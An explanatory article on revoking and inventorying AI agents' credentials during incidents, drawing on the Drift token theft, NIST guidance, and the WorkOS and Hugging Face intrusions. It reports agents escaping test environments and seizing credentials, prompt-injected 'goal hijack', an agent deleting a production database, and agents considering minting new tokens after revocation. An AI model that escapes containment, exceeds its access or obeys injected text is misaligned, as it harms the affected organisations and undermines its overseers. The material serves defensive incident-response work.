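# Revoking credentials and providing break-glass access when automated agents are involved in a security incident

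## Why revoking access is harder when the holder is an automated agent

Computer systems decide what to allow by checking credentials. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, certificate or token. When a credential leaks, or its holder starts to do damage, the people handling the incident revoke it, which ends its validity before it would have expired. If revocation cuts off their own accounts, or the sign-in system is down, they use break-glass access, a normally unused and closely watched way for people to get privileged access when the usual way fails.

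Automated agents now also hold credentials. An agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person approving each one. How to revoke an agent's credentials is not settled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

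### A support agent and what it holds

Take a company that runs a customer-support agent. The agent reads tickets, looks up customers' records, writes replies and reports software faults to the developers, making about ten requests a second. It has four ways into other systems:

- a cloud role session, which is a temporary sign-in to the company's cloud account under a role with set permissions;
- an OAuth grant to the customer database, which is a standing permission that a support manager once approved;
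- a repository token, with which it files bug reports and proposes changes to the company's code;
- a model-provider key, with which it calls the language model that drives it, at the company's expense.

The agent can also start two sub-agents, one to search old tickets and one to prepare refunds. It gives each of them part of its own authority, which is called delegation.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give software access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists revocation as one of the reasons for it. Someone who had shared a password with several applications could not cut off one of them without changing the password and cutting off all of them. Under OAuth, the support manager approves the agent's access to the database once. The authorization server, which issues tokens and records which ones it has revoked, then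 gives the agent two credentials. The agent presents the short-lived access token to the database with every request, and sends the longer-lived refresh token only to the authorization server. When the database rejects an expired access token, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new one and continues working.

An access token is either a bare identifier that the database has to look up or a self-contained token that carries its own permissions and a signature. The database can check a self-contained token without contacting the authorization server, which saves time on every request but means that a revocation may not reach the database.

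A session is a period of access that begins with a successful sign-in, and it may outlast the credential used to start it. After someone changes an email password, a browser that was already signed in may still show the inbox. An agent's cloud role session can likewise outlast a change to the agent's account.

### Five ways to end access, and how each can fall short

"Revoke", "rotate", "disable" and "kill" mean different things, though people under pressure tend to use them interchangeably. Any one of these actions can succeed completely while access continues.

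| Act | What it does | How access can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A credential reaches the end of its set lifetime | The database access token runs out, and the refresh token brings a new one within a second |
| Revocation | An administrator ends a credential early | The database grant is gone, but the repository token still works |
| Rotation | An administrator replaces a credential with a new one | The agent has a new model-provider key, but the old key is still valid and a thief has a copy |
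| Disabling an identity | The account can no longer sign in | The cloud role session that began ten minutes earlier runs on to its end |
| Stopping a process | The running software halts | A thief uses the repository token from another machine, where the agent's process never mattered |

Revoking an agent's tokens can leave an attacker with other working credentials, as a theft in August 2025 shows. Between 8 and 18 August, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The news site CyberScoop quoted a Google analyst's figure of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application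 on 20 August. This closed the known route into Salesforce, but the attackers had been searching the copied data for other secrets, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords, and any that customers had not revoked would still have worked. On 28 August the investigators confirmed that the attackers had also held tokens for a separate Drift email integration. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised and to "revoke and rotate" credentials, which are separate steps that each need checking.

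An agent's identity can also remain after responders revoke its credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, the permanent removal of an agent's identity and all its permissions. If responders only revoke credentials, the agent's registration and its trust relationships with other systems may remain, and South regards these as a dormant threat.

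After detection, the usual stages of incident response are containment, which stops further harm, eradication, which removes the causes, and recovery, which restores service. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident, so revoking a leaked token belongs at the start. The document's examples, however, put halting an infected container (a packaged, running piece of software) under containment, disabling breached accounts under eradication and changing passwords under recovery. NIST does not prescribe that order, but a team that followed it would halt the support agent at once and leave its stolen repository token valid until much later.

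### What changes when the holder is an agent

Forcing a new sign-in is a common response to a suspicious session. It keeps out a human intruder who stole a browser session but has neither the password nor the phone. An agent can always sign in again, because the software already holds whatever the sign-in requires. OAuth supports this through what Hardt calls the client credentials grant, in which the application authenticates as itself, with its own secret, and no person takes part. The support agent's cloud role session also renews without human involvement. If an administrator ends the session but leaves the role open to the agent, the agent can start a new session with one more request.

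If the support manager withdraws the database grant, however, the refresh token stops working, and according to the developer guide *Refresh Tokens* the application must then ask the user for permission again. Revocation lasts when the agent cannot regain access unless a person steps in. Responders have to work out where to revoke access so that this is true for each of the agent's credentials separately.

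Revocation is rarely instant, so the credential holder's speed matters. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) puts a human operator at about one request a second, so a revocation that takes a minute to take effect allows 60 unauthorised requests. The support agent would make 600 in the same minute.

An agent can also pass its authority to other agents. By the time an administrator revokes the support agent's tokens, its two sub-agents may be working with tokens of their own. South calls revocation along such chains "largely unsolved", and it is hardest when an agent can derive a narrower token from its own without contacting the issuer. Queued work can also run after revocation. A refund that the agent scheduled yesterday may run tonight under the payment system's credentials.

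Revoking a credential is also harder when the agent shares it. If the company's nightly build script uses the same repository token as the support agent, revoking the token stops the builds too, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Other agents share an identity with a person. South notes that services often log a call made by an agent on a user's behalf exactly as they would log the user's own, so responders can't tell from those logs whose requests they need to stop.

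Nearly all of these difficulties predate language models. A backup script signs in at three in the morning with nobody present, runs as fast as the machine allows, may share a key with four other programs, and leaves jobs in queues. The same is true of anything running under a service account, which an organisation creates for software rather than for a person. Booth and colleagues note that automation of this kind goes back well over a decade. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), who review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, state that none of the individual security principles they apply is new. An organisation that cannot cleanly revoke its scripts' keys will not be able to do so for its agents either.

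The added difficulty is that the agent chooses its own actions. A developer wrote the script's steps, so a responder can read the code and list the systems it will touch. The support agent decides at run time which tools to call, in what order, and whether to start a sub-agent, based partly on text that strangers type into tickets. No code lists the systems it will touch, so responders have to work out its reach from logs and permissions. Refusing one request also may not end the attempt. An agent that can no longer read the customer database may look for the same records in a backup that its cloud role can open.

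The same freedom makes agents harder to restrict in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, what it will need. Companies that respond by granting broad access leave their incident responders with more to revoke later. Scripts and agents can both delegate work to other jobs, but scripts do so in ways a developer specified, while an agent can divide up a task in a way nobody planned.

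### Stolen, misled or misbehaving

An alert about the support agent can have three quite different causes.

An outsider may hold a copy of one of an agent's credentials while the agent itself works normally. This happened with Drift, and attackers still use the method. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an agent-based framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The attackers' agents then used those applications to act inside the victim organisations. Attackers also steal model-provider keys. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models on somebody else's account.

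Hostile input may also have misled the agent. The security organisation OWASP (2025) puts "agent goal hijack" first in its list of the main risks of agentic applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decisions. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that the agent should send the whole customer list to an outside address, and the agent complies. The request reaches the database from the right machine with a valid token, so authentication, the check on who is making a request, correctly succeeds. The failure is in authorization, the decision whether to allow this action for this user and this task. Surapani and colleagues describe such an attack as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human user.

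In other cases, no outsider directs the agents. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by AI agents that had escaped a cybersecurity test. KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026) recounts that the agents spent days working through the company's production systems without a person picking the targets. The incident called for different work on each side, because Hugging Face faced an outside attack while whoever was running the test had to deal with their own misbehaving agents. Parakhin cites the deletion of a production database by an AI coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, as an example of the harm that slow revocation allows. The example fits only loosely, because an agent with valid access can delete a database before anyone has ordered a revocation, and faster revocation limits only what happens afterwards.

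Responders seldom know at first which of these they face. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise for response teams, involves an agent much like the one above. A booking company's support agent has made 214 changes across 19 customers' records overnight. A clerk could match its pace of about three changes a minute, so an agent does not have to be fast to do harm. The evidence points first to a cleverly worded ticket, then to a programming fault that exposed every customer's data, then to an update of the language model. After an hour, the team learns from another log that somebody outside the agent's network had used its credential to export guest records ninety minutes before the ticket existed. When the team goes to revoke that credential, it finds a second one with the same name, which a departed contractor's account had created eleven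 days earlier.

The exercise is designed to confuse, but it is believable that the damage would happen before anyone found the cause. Under each of those explanations, the harm is done through the agent's credentials, so the first step is usually to revoke them and halt the agent. Halting the agent alone would not have stopped whoever ran the export. Revoking a credential can destroy a lead, however, so teams in the exercise have to say what they would capture first.

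After that, the work depends on what went wrong. If someone stole the credential, the team has to find every stored copy and search whatever the thief read for further secrets, as the Drift victims had to. The agent itself may be sound, in which case it can return to service once it has new credentials and the old ones no longer work. If a ticket misled the agent, new credentials don't help, because the ticket may still be in the queue and the agent will read it again on restart. The team has to remove the malicious text and limit what any ticket can trigger. If the agent went wrong without outside interference, its model, instructions and tools are all suspect, and issuing new credentials before someone has worked out which was at fault would only allow the agent to do the same thing again.

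## Preparing agent identities and credentials so that they can be revoked

Responders can revoke the support agent's credentials quickly only if somebody has already recorded which credentials it holds, who can revoke each one and what else will stop working as a result. Without such a record, even publicly leaked credentials tend to stay valid.

GitGuardian, a security company, scans public code on the hosting site GitHub for secrets such as passwords and keys. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that when the company retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. The share was higher for newer leaks, at 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If the years are comparable, about a quarter of leaked secrets stop working within the first year, and far fewer stop working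 in each later year.

GitGuardian sells software for finding and replacing leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its 64% figure also does not cover all leaked secrets, because the sample leaves out those that stopped working before the company could confirm them and those of types it cannot test automatically. But it is easy to check whether a key works, and two tests a year apart gave similar results.

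According to GitGuardian, teams leave leaked keys active because they are afraid of causing an outage. The same key may be in build systems, container images and several code repositories, and a team that cannot replace it everywhere leaves it alone. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), a promotional article by GitGuardian in The Hacker News, explains that a security engineer can see that a leaked key is valid and dangerous, but not which services will fail without it. The developers who would know are busy, and the alert they receive contains only a file path and the type of secret, so the request stays in their backlog.

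### An identity and an owner for each agent

The first step is to give the agent its own account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, reports that people commonly give agents their personal credentials. It recommends that each agent instead have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. If the support agent signs in as the support manager, revoking its credentials also locks out the manager, who may be helping to handle the incident. Agents that run on an employee's computer often have this problem because they use the employee's local account.

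Experts differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent. Surapani and colleagues prefer a stable identity record combined with short-lived, narrow permissions, and Booth and colleagues leave the question open and put it to the public. A stable record is more useful for revocation because it will still exist when responders need to disable it, and they can search for its name in older logs. Short-lived identities, however, let responders stop one run of an agent while the others keep working. The company can get both benefits by keeping one permanent record for the support agent and giving each run, and each of the two sub-agents, an identifier that points back to it. Responders could then stop the refund sub-agent while the other keeps searching old tickets.

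Each record also needs a named owner, a person who knows what the agent is for and what will break without it. Otherwise, responders may have nobody to ask about a credential like the departed contractor's in the Synergetic Solutions exercise. The owner needs a deputy, and the company has to name a new owner whenever the current one leaves.

Outsiders who find a leaked credential also need someone to contact. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and traced some of them to certificates that websites were using to prove their identity. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warning emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificates became invalid only after GitGuardian contacted the authorities that had issued them. The record should therefore include a contact at each credential's issuer, who may be able to revoke it when the holder cannot or does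 not.

Surapani and colleagues list what else to record at registration. Some of it would be the same for any program, such as the issuer, the creation date and the permitted environments. Other entries are particular to agents:

- the model that drives the agent;
- its memory stores and the sources it retrieves text from;
- its right to create sub-agents;
- the actions for which it needs a person's approval.

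Where a platform creates many agents from one template, as Microsoft's does, the template belongs in the record too.

Such records can go out of date even when nobody changes the agent's code. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. They recommend requiring a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, a tool's definition changes or an agent gains the right to delegate. They also warn about "shadow agents", which employees set up without registering them, often with a shared key. A company can't revoke an agent's access if it doesn't know the agent exists. Strict rules can lead more people to skip registration, so Surapani and colleagues want registering an agent to be easier than avoiding registration. For example, a company might issue working credentials within minutes to anyone who fills in the registration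 form.

### Listing every credential and what depends on it

In addition to a record of each agent's identity and permissions, the company needs an inventory of the agents' credentials. In *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, a post for the small security firm AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) recommends recording each credential's issuer and lifetime, the systems that accept it, the resources it gives access to and the people who can revoke it. The inventory also needs columns for each credential's storage location and dependencies. The table below shows what the company might find when it first lists the support agent's credentials.

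| Credential | Where copies are | How long it lasts | What else depends on it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud role session | The agent's memory | One hour, then the agent starts another | Both sub-agents | Cloud team |
| Database access token | The agent's memory | One hour | Ticket-search sub-agent | Database team, if the database checks for revocation |
| Database refresh token | Settings file | Until somebody withdraws the grant | Every new access token | Support manager, database team |
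| Repository token | Settings file, build server, one developer's laptop | No expiry | Nightly build | Head of development |
| Model-provider key | Settings file, an old chat message | No expiry | The agent and both sub-agents | Only the engineer who opened the account |
| Sub-agents' own tokens | The sub-agents' memory | 15 minutes | Refunds in progress | Nobody knows yet |

Several of these entries require work before any incident. The nightly build needs its own repository token, so that revoking the agent's token does not stop the builds. A second person needs the right to revoke the model-provider key, in case the engineer is asleep or on holiday. Somebody also has to find out how to revoke the sub-agents' tokens.

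The column for copies is the hardest to complete. Malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from developers' computers and build machines. GitGuardian analysed what it had taken from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. A secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and the caches of programming tools. Copies can also be outside code, since about 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian recorded inside organisations came entirely from tools such as Slack and Jira. Agents add more places to search. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools.

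Deleting copies of a credential does not end the access it gives. When GitGuardian scanned container registries left open to the public, some owners closed theirs within weeks, but several of the exposed credentials still worked afterwards.

The inventory should also show which credentials can create others. Wes describes a test in which a team from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, acted as attackers and used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential. That credential kept working after the defenders had dealt with the affected user. If the support agent's cloud role can create access keys, the inventory should record that so responders know to look for new keys after revoking the session. A service may also have its own sessions. Wes suggests asking the owner of each important application whether disabling an identity also ends that application's sessions,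 and treating an unclear answer as a gap.

For routine credential replacement, the article in The Hacker News advises "Revoke last, never first". The team issues a new credential, moves every program over to it, watches for failures and only then revokes the old one. This order is sensible for a key nobody has abused, but if a thief is already using the key, each step before revocation gives the thief more time. If a company has already given each program its own token, it can revoke the agent's token at once, and only the agent stops working.

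### Keeping development apart from production

Developers often choose weak credentials for testing because a test system holds nothing valuable. These credentials are dangerous if production, the live system that serves customers, also accepts them.

WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies, had an internal tool that its sales staff used to look up customers' accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the tool's API was open to the internet and accepted a weak credential intended for developers' own machines. An AI agent found the API, guessed the credential and first got in on 25 October. On 30 October it copied records in bulk, including contact details and excerpts from conversations with customers. WorkOS noticed later that day, after the copying had finished, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

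WorkOS closed public access to the tool the same day. The tool drew on several other systems, and by 31 October the company had also revoked or rotated their credentials. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), placed the intrusion in the context of a rise in attacks by AI agents. Four days later the company corrected this account, saying that a security researcher had been running tests with ARTEX, a framework that attackers have also used, and that the agent had escaped from its test environment. The researcher confirmed that they had deleted the data and had not shared it.

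WorkOS listed four gaps: the weak credential, exposure to the internet, no rate limit on requests, and monitoring that missed the first access. Regular rotation would not have helped if the replacement was just as easy to guess. There was no control to stop a development credential from reaching production. A company can add one by having the production system reject every credential issued for development, and by testing this before each release.

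A much larger breach had a similar cause. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how foreign attackers obtained a signing key meant for consumer accounts. An issuer uses this secret key to sign its tokens, so anyone who holds it can forge them. Because of faults in how tokens were checked, the forgeries also worked in business and government systems, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

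The test copy of the support agent has its own identity, its own four credentials and a separate database of invented customers. If a developer's laptop leaks a test token, the company can revoke the token without interrupting service to customers.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

A language model can repeat anything in its context, which is the text it is working from. If the support agent's repository token is in that text, a cleverly worded ticket may persuade the agent to include it in a reply. A credential broker, also called a gateway, removes this risk by holding the secrets itself. A request through a broker takes these steps:

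1. The agent asks for an action, such as filing a bug report, without supplying a token.
2. The broker confirms which agent is asking and checks whether it may take this action.
3. The broker adds the repository token and sends the request on.
4. The repository answers, and the broker passes the answer back without the token.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a version of this called a credential wallet. It runs as a separate process, keeps private keys out of the model's context and returns only signed results. It gives the same message for every refusal so that an attacker cannot learn its rules by trial and error. Their paper is a design proposal, and they acknowledge a remaining risk that depends on how carefully a company builds the wallet.

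A broker also simplifies revocation. If responders tell it to refuse the support agent, the agent loses access to every service it reaches through the broker, and nobody has to track down copies of tokens on the agent's machine. This is most valuable for credentials that are hard to restrict or make short-lived, such as the model-provider key. NHIMG, a trade group concerned with software identities, calls a broker combined with frequent rotation the "least bad option" for such keys.

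The agent still has to prove its identity to the broker, and using a permanent password for this would recreate the problem. Surapani and colleagues suggest separating proof of identity from permission to act. The system that runs the agent confirms its identity, for example by issuing a short-lived certificate, which the agent can use only to request permission. The broker grants permission separately, after checking the particular request. The refund sub-agent would get authority for one refund when it needs it and have none otherwise.

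A broker that checks only an agent's identity does not protect against a misled agent. If a ticket tricks the support agent into requesting the whole customer list, the broker will add the credential and send the request on. It has to check the content of the request too, for example by refusing any query for more than one customer's records. The company also has to remove old copies of the credentials, because an agent that finds one in a forgotten settings file can bypass the broker. The NIST blog post warns that agents pursuing a goal may find and use orphaned credentials, and that they can ask people for input in the middle of a task, possibly including a password.

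The broker becomes a valuable target because it holds the secrets of every agent that uses it, and when it fails, all of those agents stop. Responders need a way to reach the underlying services without it.

### Choosing how long credentials last

A short lifetime limits the harm from a stolen token even if nobody notices the theft. If the database access token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour, and on average for about half an hour. A short lifetime doesn't help if the thief can also renew the token, or if the agent is misbehaving, because the agent will keep renewing its own token. Short lifetimes therefore work best when responders can tell the issuer to refuse renewals, so that the agent's access ends when its current token expires.

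Shorter token lifetimes make more work for the issuer and make agents more dependent on it. The calculation below assumes that an agent renews each token halfway through its life, so that it always has some time left before the token expires.

| Token lifetime | Longest use of a stolen token | Renewals per token per day | Issuer outage that every agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 48 | 30 minutes |
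| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 192 | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 576 | 2.5 minutes |

The extra load is modest, since a thousand agents with one five-minute token each would make about seven renewal requests a second. Dependence on the issuer is more serious, because an issuer outage longer than five minutes would stop every agent in the company, even during an incident, when some of them may be helping the responders. A fast agent can also still do a great deal before a five-minute token expires.

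The other approach is to check with the issuer each time an agent presents a token. Subramanian and Sengupta think this is usually worth the delay, because they consider it "extremely hard or even impossible" to revoke a token that services validate entirely offline. Refresh tokens are a compromise, because they let the issuer stop issuing new access tokens without having to make existing ones revocable.

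Short-lived access tokens can also make it easy to miss that the underlying permission has no end date. In the April 2026 case involving the web-hosting company Vercel and the AI company Context.ai, a broad OAuth grant stayed valid for weeks. The support agent's database grant will keep producing one-hour tokens until somebody withdraws it. The company that runs the agent should give the grant a review date, restrict it to the records the agent needs, and withdraw it when the agent no longer uses it.

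### NIST's recommendations on tokens and signing keys

The most detailed official advice is NIST's Interagency Report 8587, written with CISA for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. Following it is voluntary, and Mascellino reports these main points:

- Access tokens and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
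- Organisations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most damage, and within a year elsewhere.
- In systems of moderate impact and above, signing keys must be in hardware-backed or isolated storage and never remain on the servers that use them.
- Each signing key should cover the narrowest sensible area.
- Every token must name its audience, meaning the service it is for, and services must reject a token that names none.
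- Nobody may write tokens to logs.

The draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) limited how long a signing key could be used, based on where the system ran. It allowed 30 days for a key that a cloud provider used across several customers, three months for a key that served a single customer, and a year for a system on an organisation's own premises. The final version sets different limits, so companies that planned around the draft should check their schedules against it.

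In explaining the draft's one-hour limit, Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote that a single threshold was hard to set and that they wanted cloud providers to let customers adjust it. They considered a longer token lifetime easier to justify where the issuer can revoke tokens, where monitoring can detect a stolen one, or where a token works only for a holder who also has a matching private key. For refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, such as the support agent's, they recommended monitoring and device registration, with revocation and a matching private key wherever possible.

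They also recommended an inventory of signing keys that records each key's purpose, location and expected lifetime. The inventory matters in an emergency because withdrawing a signing key invalidates every token signed with it, including those of agents not involved in the incident. If one key signs tokens for the whole company, responders may hesitate to withdraw it. Giving each group of systems its own key means that fewer agents lose access when one is withdrawn. Routine replacement does not invalidate tokens straight away, because services usually accept both the old and new keys for a while.

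The report applies only partly to the support agent. Mascellino notes that it covers signed tokens that AI agents use but not the wider risks of agents' access, on which NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, explains that the report mainly covers tokens signed with a private key that services check with a public one. The database access token may be of that type, but the repository token and model-provider key are not if they are plain strings of characters. The company's inventory shows that these two never expire. The company has to set its own expiry limits for them, perhaps 30 days with automatic replacement, or keep them behind the broker.

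### Suspending an agent without deleting it

Surapani and colleagues describe an agent's life in four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. The support agent might pass through them like this:

| State | What the agent can do | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet; it has a record and an owner but no working credentials | The approval and the list of permitted tools |
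| Active | Obtain credentials and use its tools | The record and a log of its actions |
| Suspended | Nothing; issuers and the broker refuse it | Everything, including its settings and memory |
| Retired | Nothing, permanently | The record and logs, but no permissions or trust relationships |

Many events can justify suspending an agent. Besides leaks and suspicious behaviour, Surapani and colleagues list a change of model or instructions, the removal of a tool and the corruption of an agent's memory as triggers for revocation. Some of these events turn out to be harmless, so suspension has to be easy to reverse. An employee who can suspend the support agent at two in the morning and restore it at nine will hesitate less than one who can only delete it.

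Deletion can also destroy evidence. Surapani and colleagues separate it from revocation to preserve audit records, which show who was responsible for an action. If an administrator deletes the support agent's account, the database logs may still contain its identifier, but nobody can look up whose agent it was or what it had permission to do. Deletion may also let somebody else register the agent's name, and two identities with the same name would confuse an investigation.

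Agents left suspended indefinitely pose a different risk because they keep their permissions and trust relationships, which are the dormant threat that South described. The company should set a date by which the owner either returns a suspended agent to service or retires it. Retiring an agent removes its permissions and keeps its history.

Changing the support agent's state to "suspended" in the register only works if it makes the cloud provider, the authorization server and the broker reject the agent's requests. Somebody has to revoke by hand any credential that those systems do not control. For this agent, that could include the repository token and the model-provider key, so the register should list revoking each one as a separate step, and a drill can show whether the list is complete.

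## Deciding what to cut off, in what order and on whose authority

When an alert about the support agent arrives, the company has a list of the credentials the agent holds, but it seldom knows which of them an intruder has copied, or whether there is an intruder at all. Someone still has to decide within minutes how much access to revoke. The harm continues if they revoke too little, but revoking too much can stop the business and sometimes disable the tools the responders rely on.

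### How widely to cut

| Scope | Reason to choose it | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| One token | It leaked from a known place that held nothing else | One function, such as filing bug reports |
| All tokens of one type | The system that issues or stores them leaked | Every program that uses that type, such as everything that reads the customer database |
| One agent | The agent is misbehaving, or nobody knows which of its credentials leaked | Replies to customers and refunds in progress |
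| Every agent built from one template | The fault is in something they share, such as the model or a tool | The same service in every department that uses the template |
| All agents in the organisation | An intruder may control the system that runs the agents or issues their credentials | All work done by agents, including any that are helping the responders |
| A whole vendor integration | The vendor has had a breach and cannot say which tokens are safe | Every link to that vendor, including links to products with no known problem |

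Disconnecting a vendor integration comes last because a platform that does this may affect hundreds of companies at once. For a single company, disconnecting the integration can be a smaller step than stopping all its agents.

Responders should revoke every credential an intruder could have copied, because the logs show only the ones used so far. If the support agent's repository token turns up alone in an old build file, revoking that token is enough. If the agent's settings file has leaked, the intruder also has the database refresh token and the model-provider key, so the team has to revoke all three. When nobody can tell what leaked, cutting off the whole agent is quicker than finding out.

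Cutting off every agent built from one template requires a complete list of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from security tests at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down one more version from that family, a little-used one it had missed earlier.

### How the cut widened in the Salesloft Drift case

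In response to the Drift thefts of August 2025, Salesforce helped cut off access in three steps, each wider than the last. The first was the revocation of Drift's tokens on 20 August, when Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace, as Larsen and colleagues report. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) record that the company disabled the connection between Drift and Salesforce altogether on 27 August, then disabled every integration with Salesloft's products as a precaution on 28 August.

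On 9 August, the attackers used tokens for the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's investigators confirmed this only on 28 August, and Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the integration. The revocation on 20 August had covered only the part of Drift where people had seen the theft, which did not include the email tokens.

The widest cut also affected customers of Salesloft's other products. In the status notice *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft told them to import contacts from spreadsheets and to keep selling with its own email and phone functions. In an update on 7 September, Salesforce (2025) cited repairs by Salesloft that the security firm Mandiant had checked, but kept Drift disabled. Martin reported the return of the other integrations in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift)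 Following Hacks*. Customers had gone without them for about ten days.

Such a precaution is hard to judge afterwards, because if no further theft follows, nobody can tell whether the cut prevented one. But on 28 August Salesforce had good reason to doubt that a narrow cut would be enough, because investigators had just found that the attackers had reached further than everyone had assumed eight days earlier.

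### Narrowing, suspending or revoking

Responders also have to choose how severely to restrict an agent. Narrowing its permissions leaves it running with less authority. The company could limit the support agent to one customer's record at a time and stop it from preparing refunds while someone investigates. Customers would still get replies, so this suits a weak alert about an agent that many people depend on. It also restricts anyone who has stolen the agent's credentials, provided the database checks permissions at every request. But a self-contained token may keep its original permissions until it expires. Responders can also narrow permissions for many agents at once. In its response on 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from workloads in the affected research system.

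Suspending the agent stops its replies to customers, but it is the safer choice when nobody can predict what the agent will do next. Suspension is not enough if someone has stolen a token, because the token may start working again as soon as the company reactivates the agent.

A revoked credential can't be reinstated, so to restore service the company has to issue a new one and deliver it to every program that needs it. Stolen credentials always need to be revoked. If a ticket misled the agent, or the agent went wrong by itself, suspension may be enough, as long as no credential ended up in a reply, a log or another agent's memory.

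NIST suggests considering how long each containment measure should last. Its examples are an emergency workaround to be removed within hours, a temporary one to be removed within two weeks, and a permanent solution. Narrowed permissions need a review date, as suspensions do.

### How Hugging Face ended the agents' access

The access that responders need to cut off can grow quickly, as it did in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code in one part of that system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, they also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging service. Revoking one machine's credentials might have been enough at the start, but two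 days later Hugging Face had to deal with all of these systems.

Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers, and revoked and replaced the credentials it knew they had taken. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread over a weekend, so the change suggests the company thought its weekend response had been too slow.

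The delay gave the agents time for thousands of attempts. A diagram in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) shows about 17,600 actions over the whole attack, 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, an average of 320 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 failed, so the number of actions overstates the harm. Hugging Face said the failures barely slowed the agents, because they could replace a failed approach so quickly.

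Revocation does not account for the whole decline in the agents' activity, which had already fallen sharply beforehand. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, found that many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they do not know what.

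On 13 July, some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One considered making a new token, then decided to wait. Another attributed the error to maintenance or an overloaded service. A third told the other agents that a token was now invalid. METR relied on AI tools to find passages in about 1,300 very long transcripts, so these cases show what agents may do after a revocation but not how often they do it.

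### The order of action

An agent that considers making a new token is a good reason to close off the supply of new credentials before anything else. For the support agent, the order would be:

1. **Stop the issue of new credentials.** The authorization server refuses the agent's refresh token, the cloud team closes the role to new sessions, and the agent loses any right to create keys. Until this happens, the agent or a thief can replace each credential as fast as the team revokes it.
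2. **End live sessions.** The cloud role session and the current database access token would otherwise continue to work for up to an hour. With no new ones coming, each session that ends stays ended.
3. **Revoke the credentials that the agent created or could read.** These include the sub-agents' tokens and any password in a file the agent had permission to open. Responders do this third because the list can grow for as long as the agent has a live session.
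4. **Replace shared secrets.** This takes longest, because other programs need the new secret before the old one goes. It also comes last because an intruder who still had a session could read the replacement.

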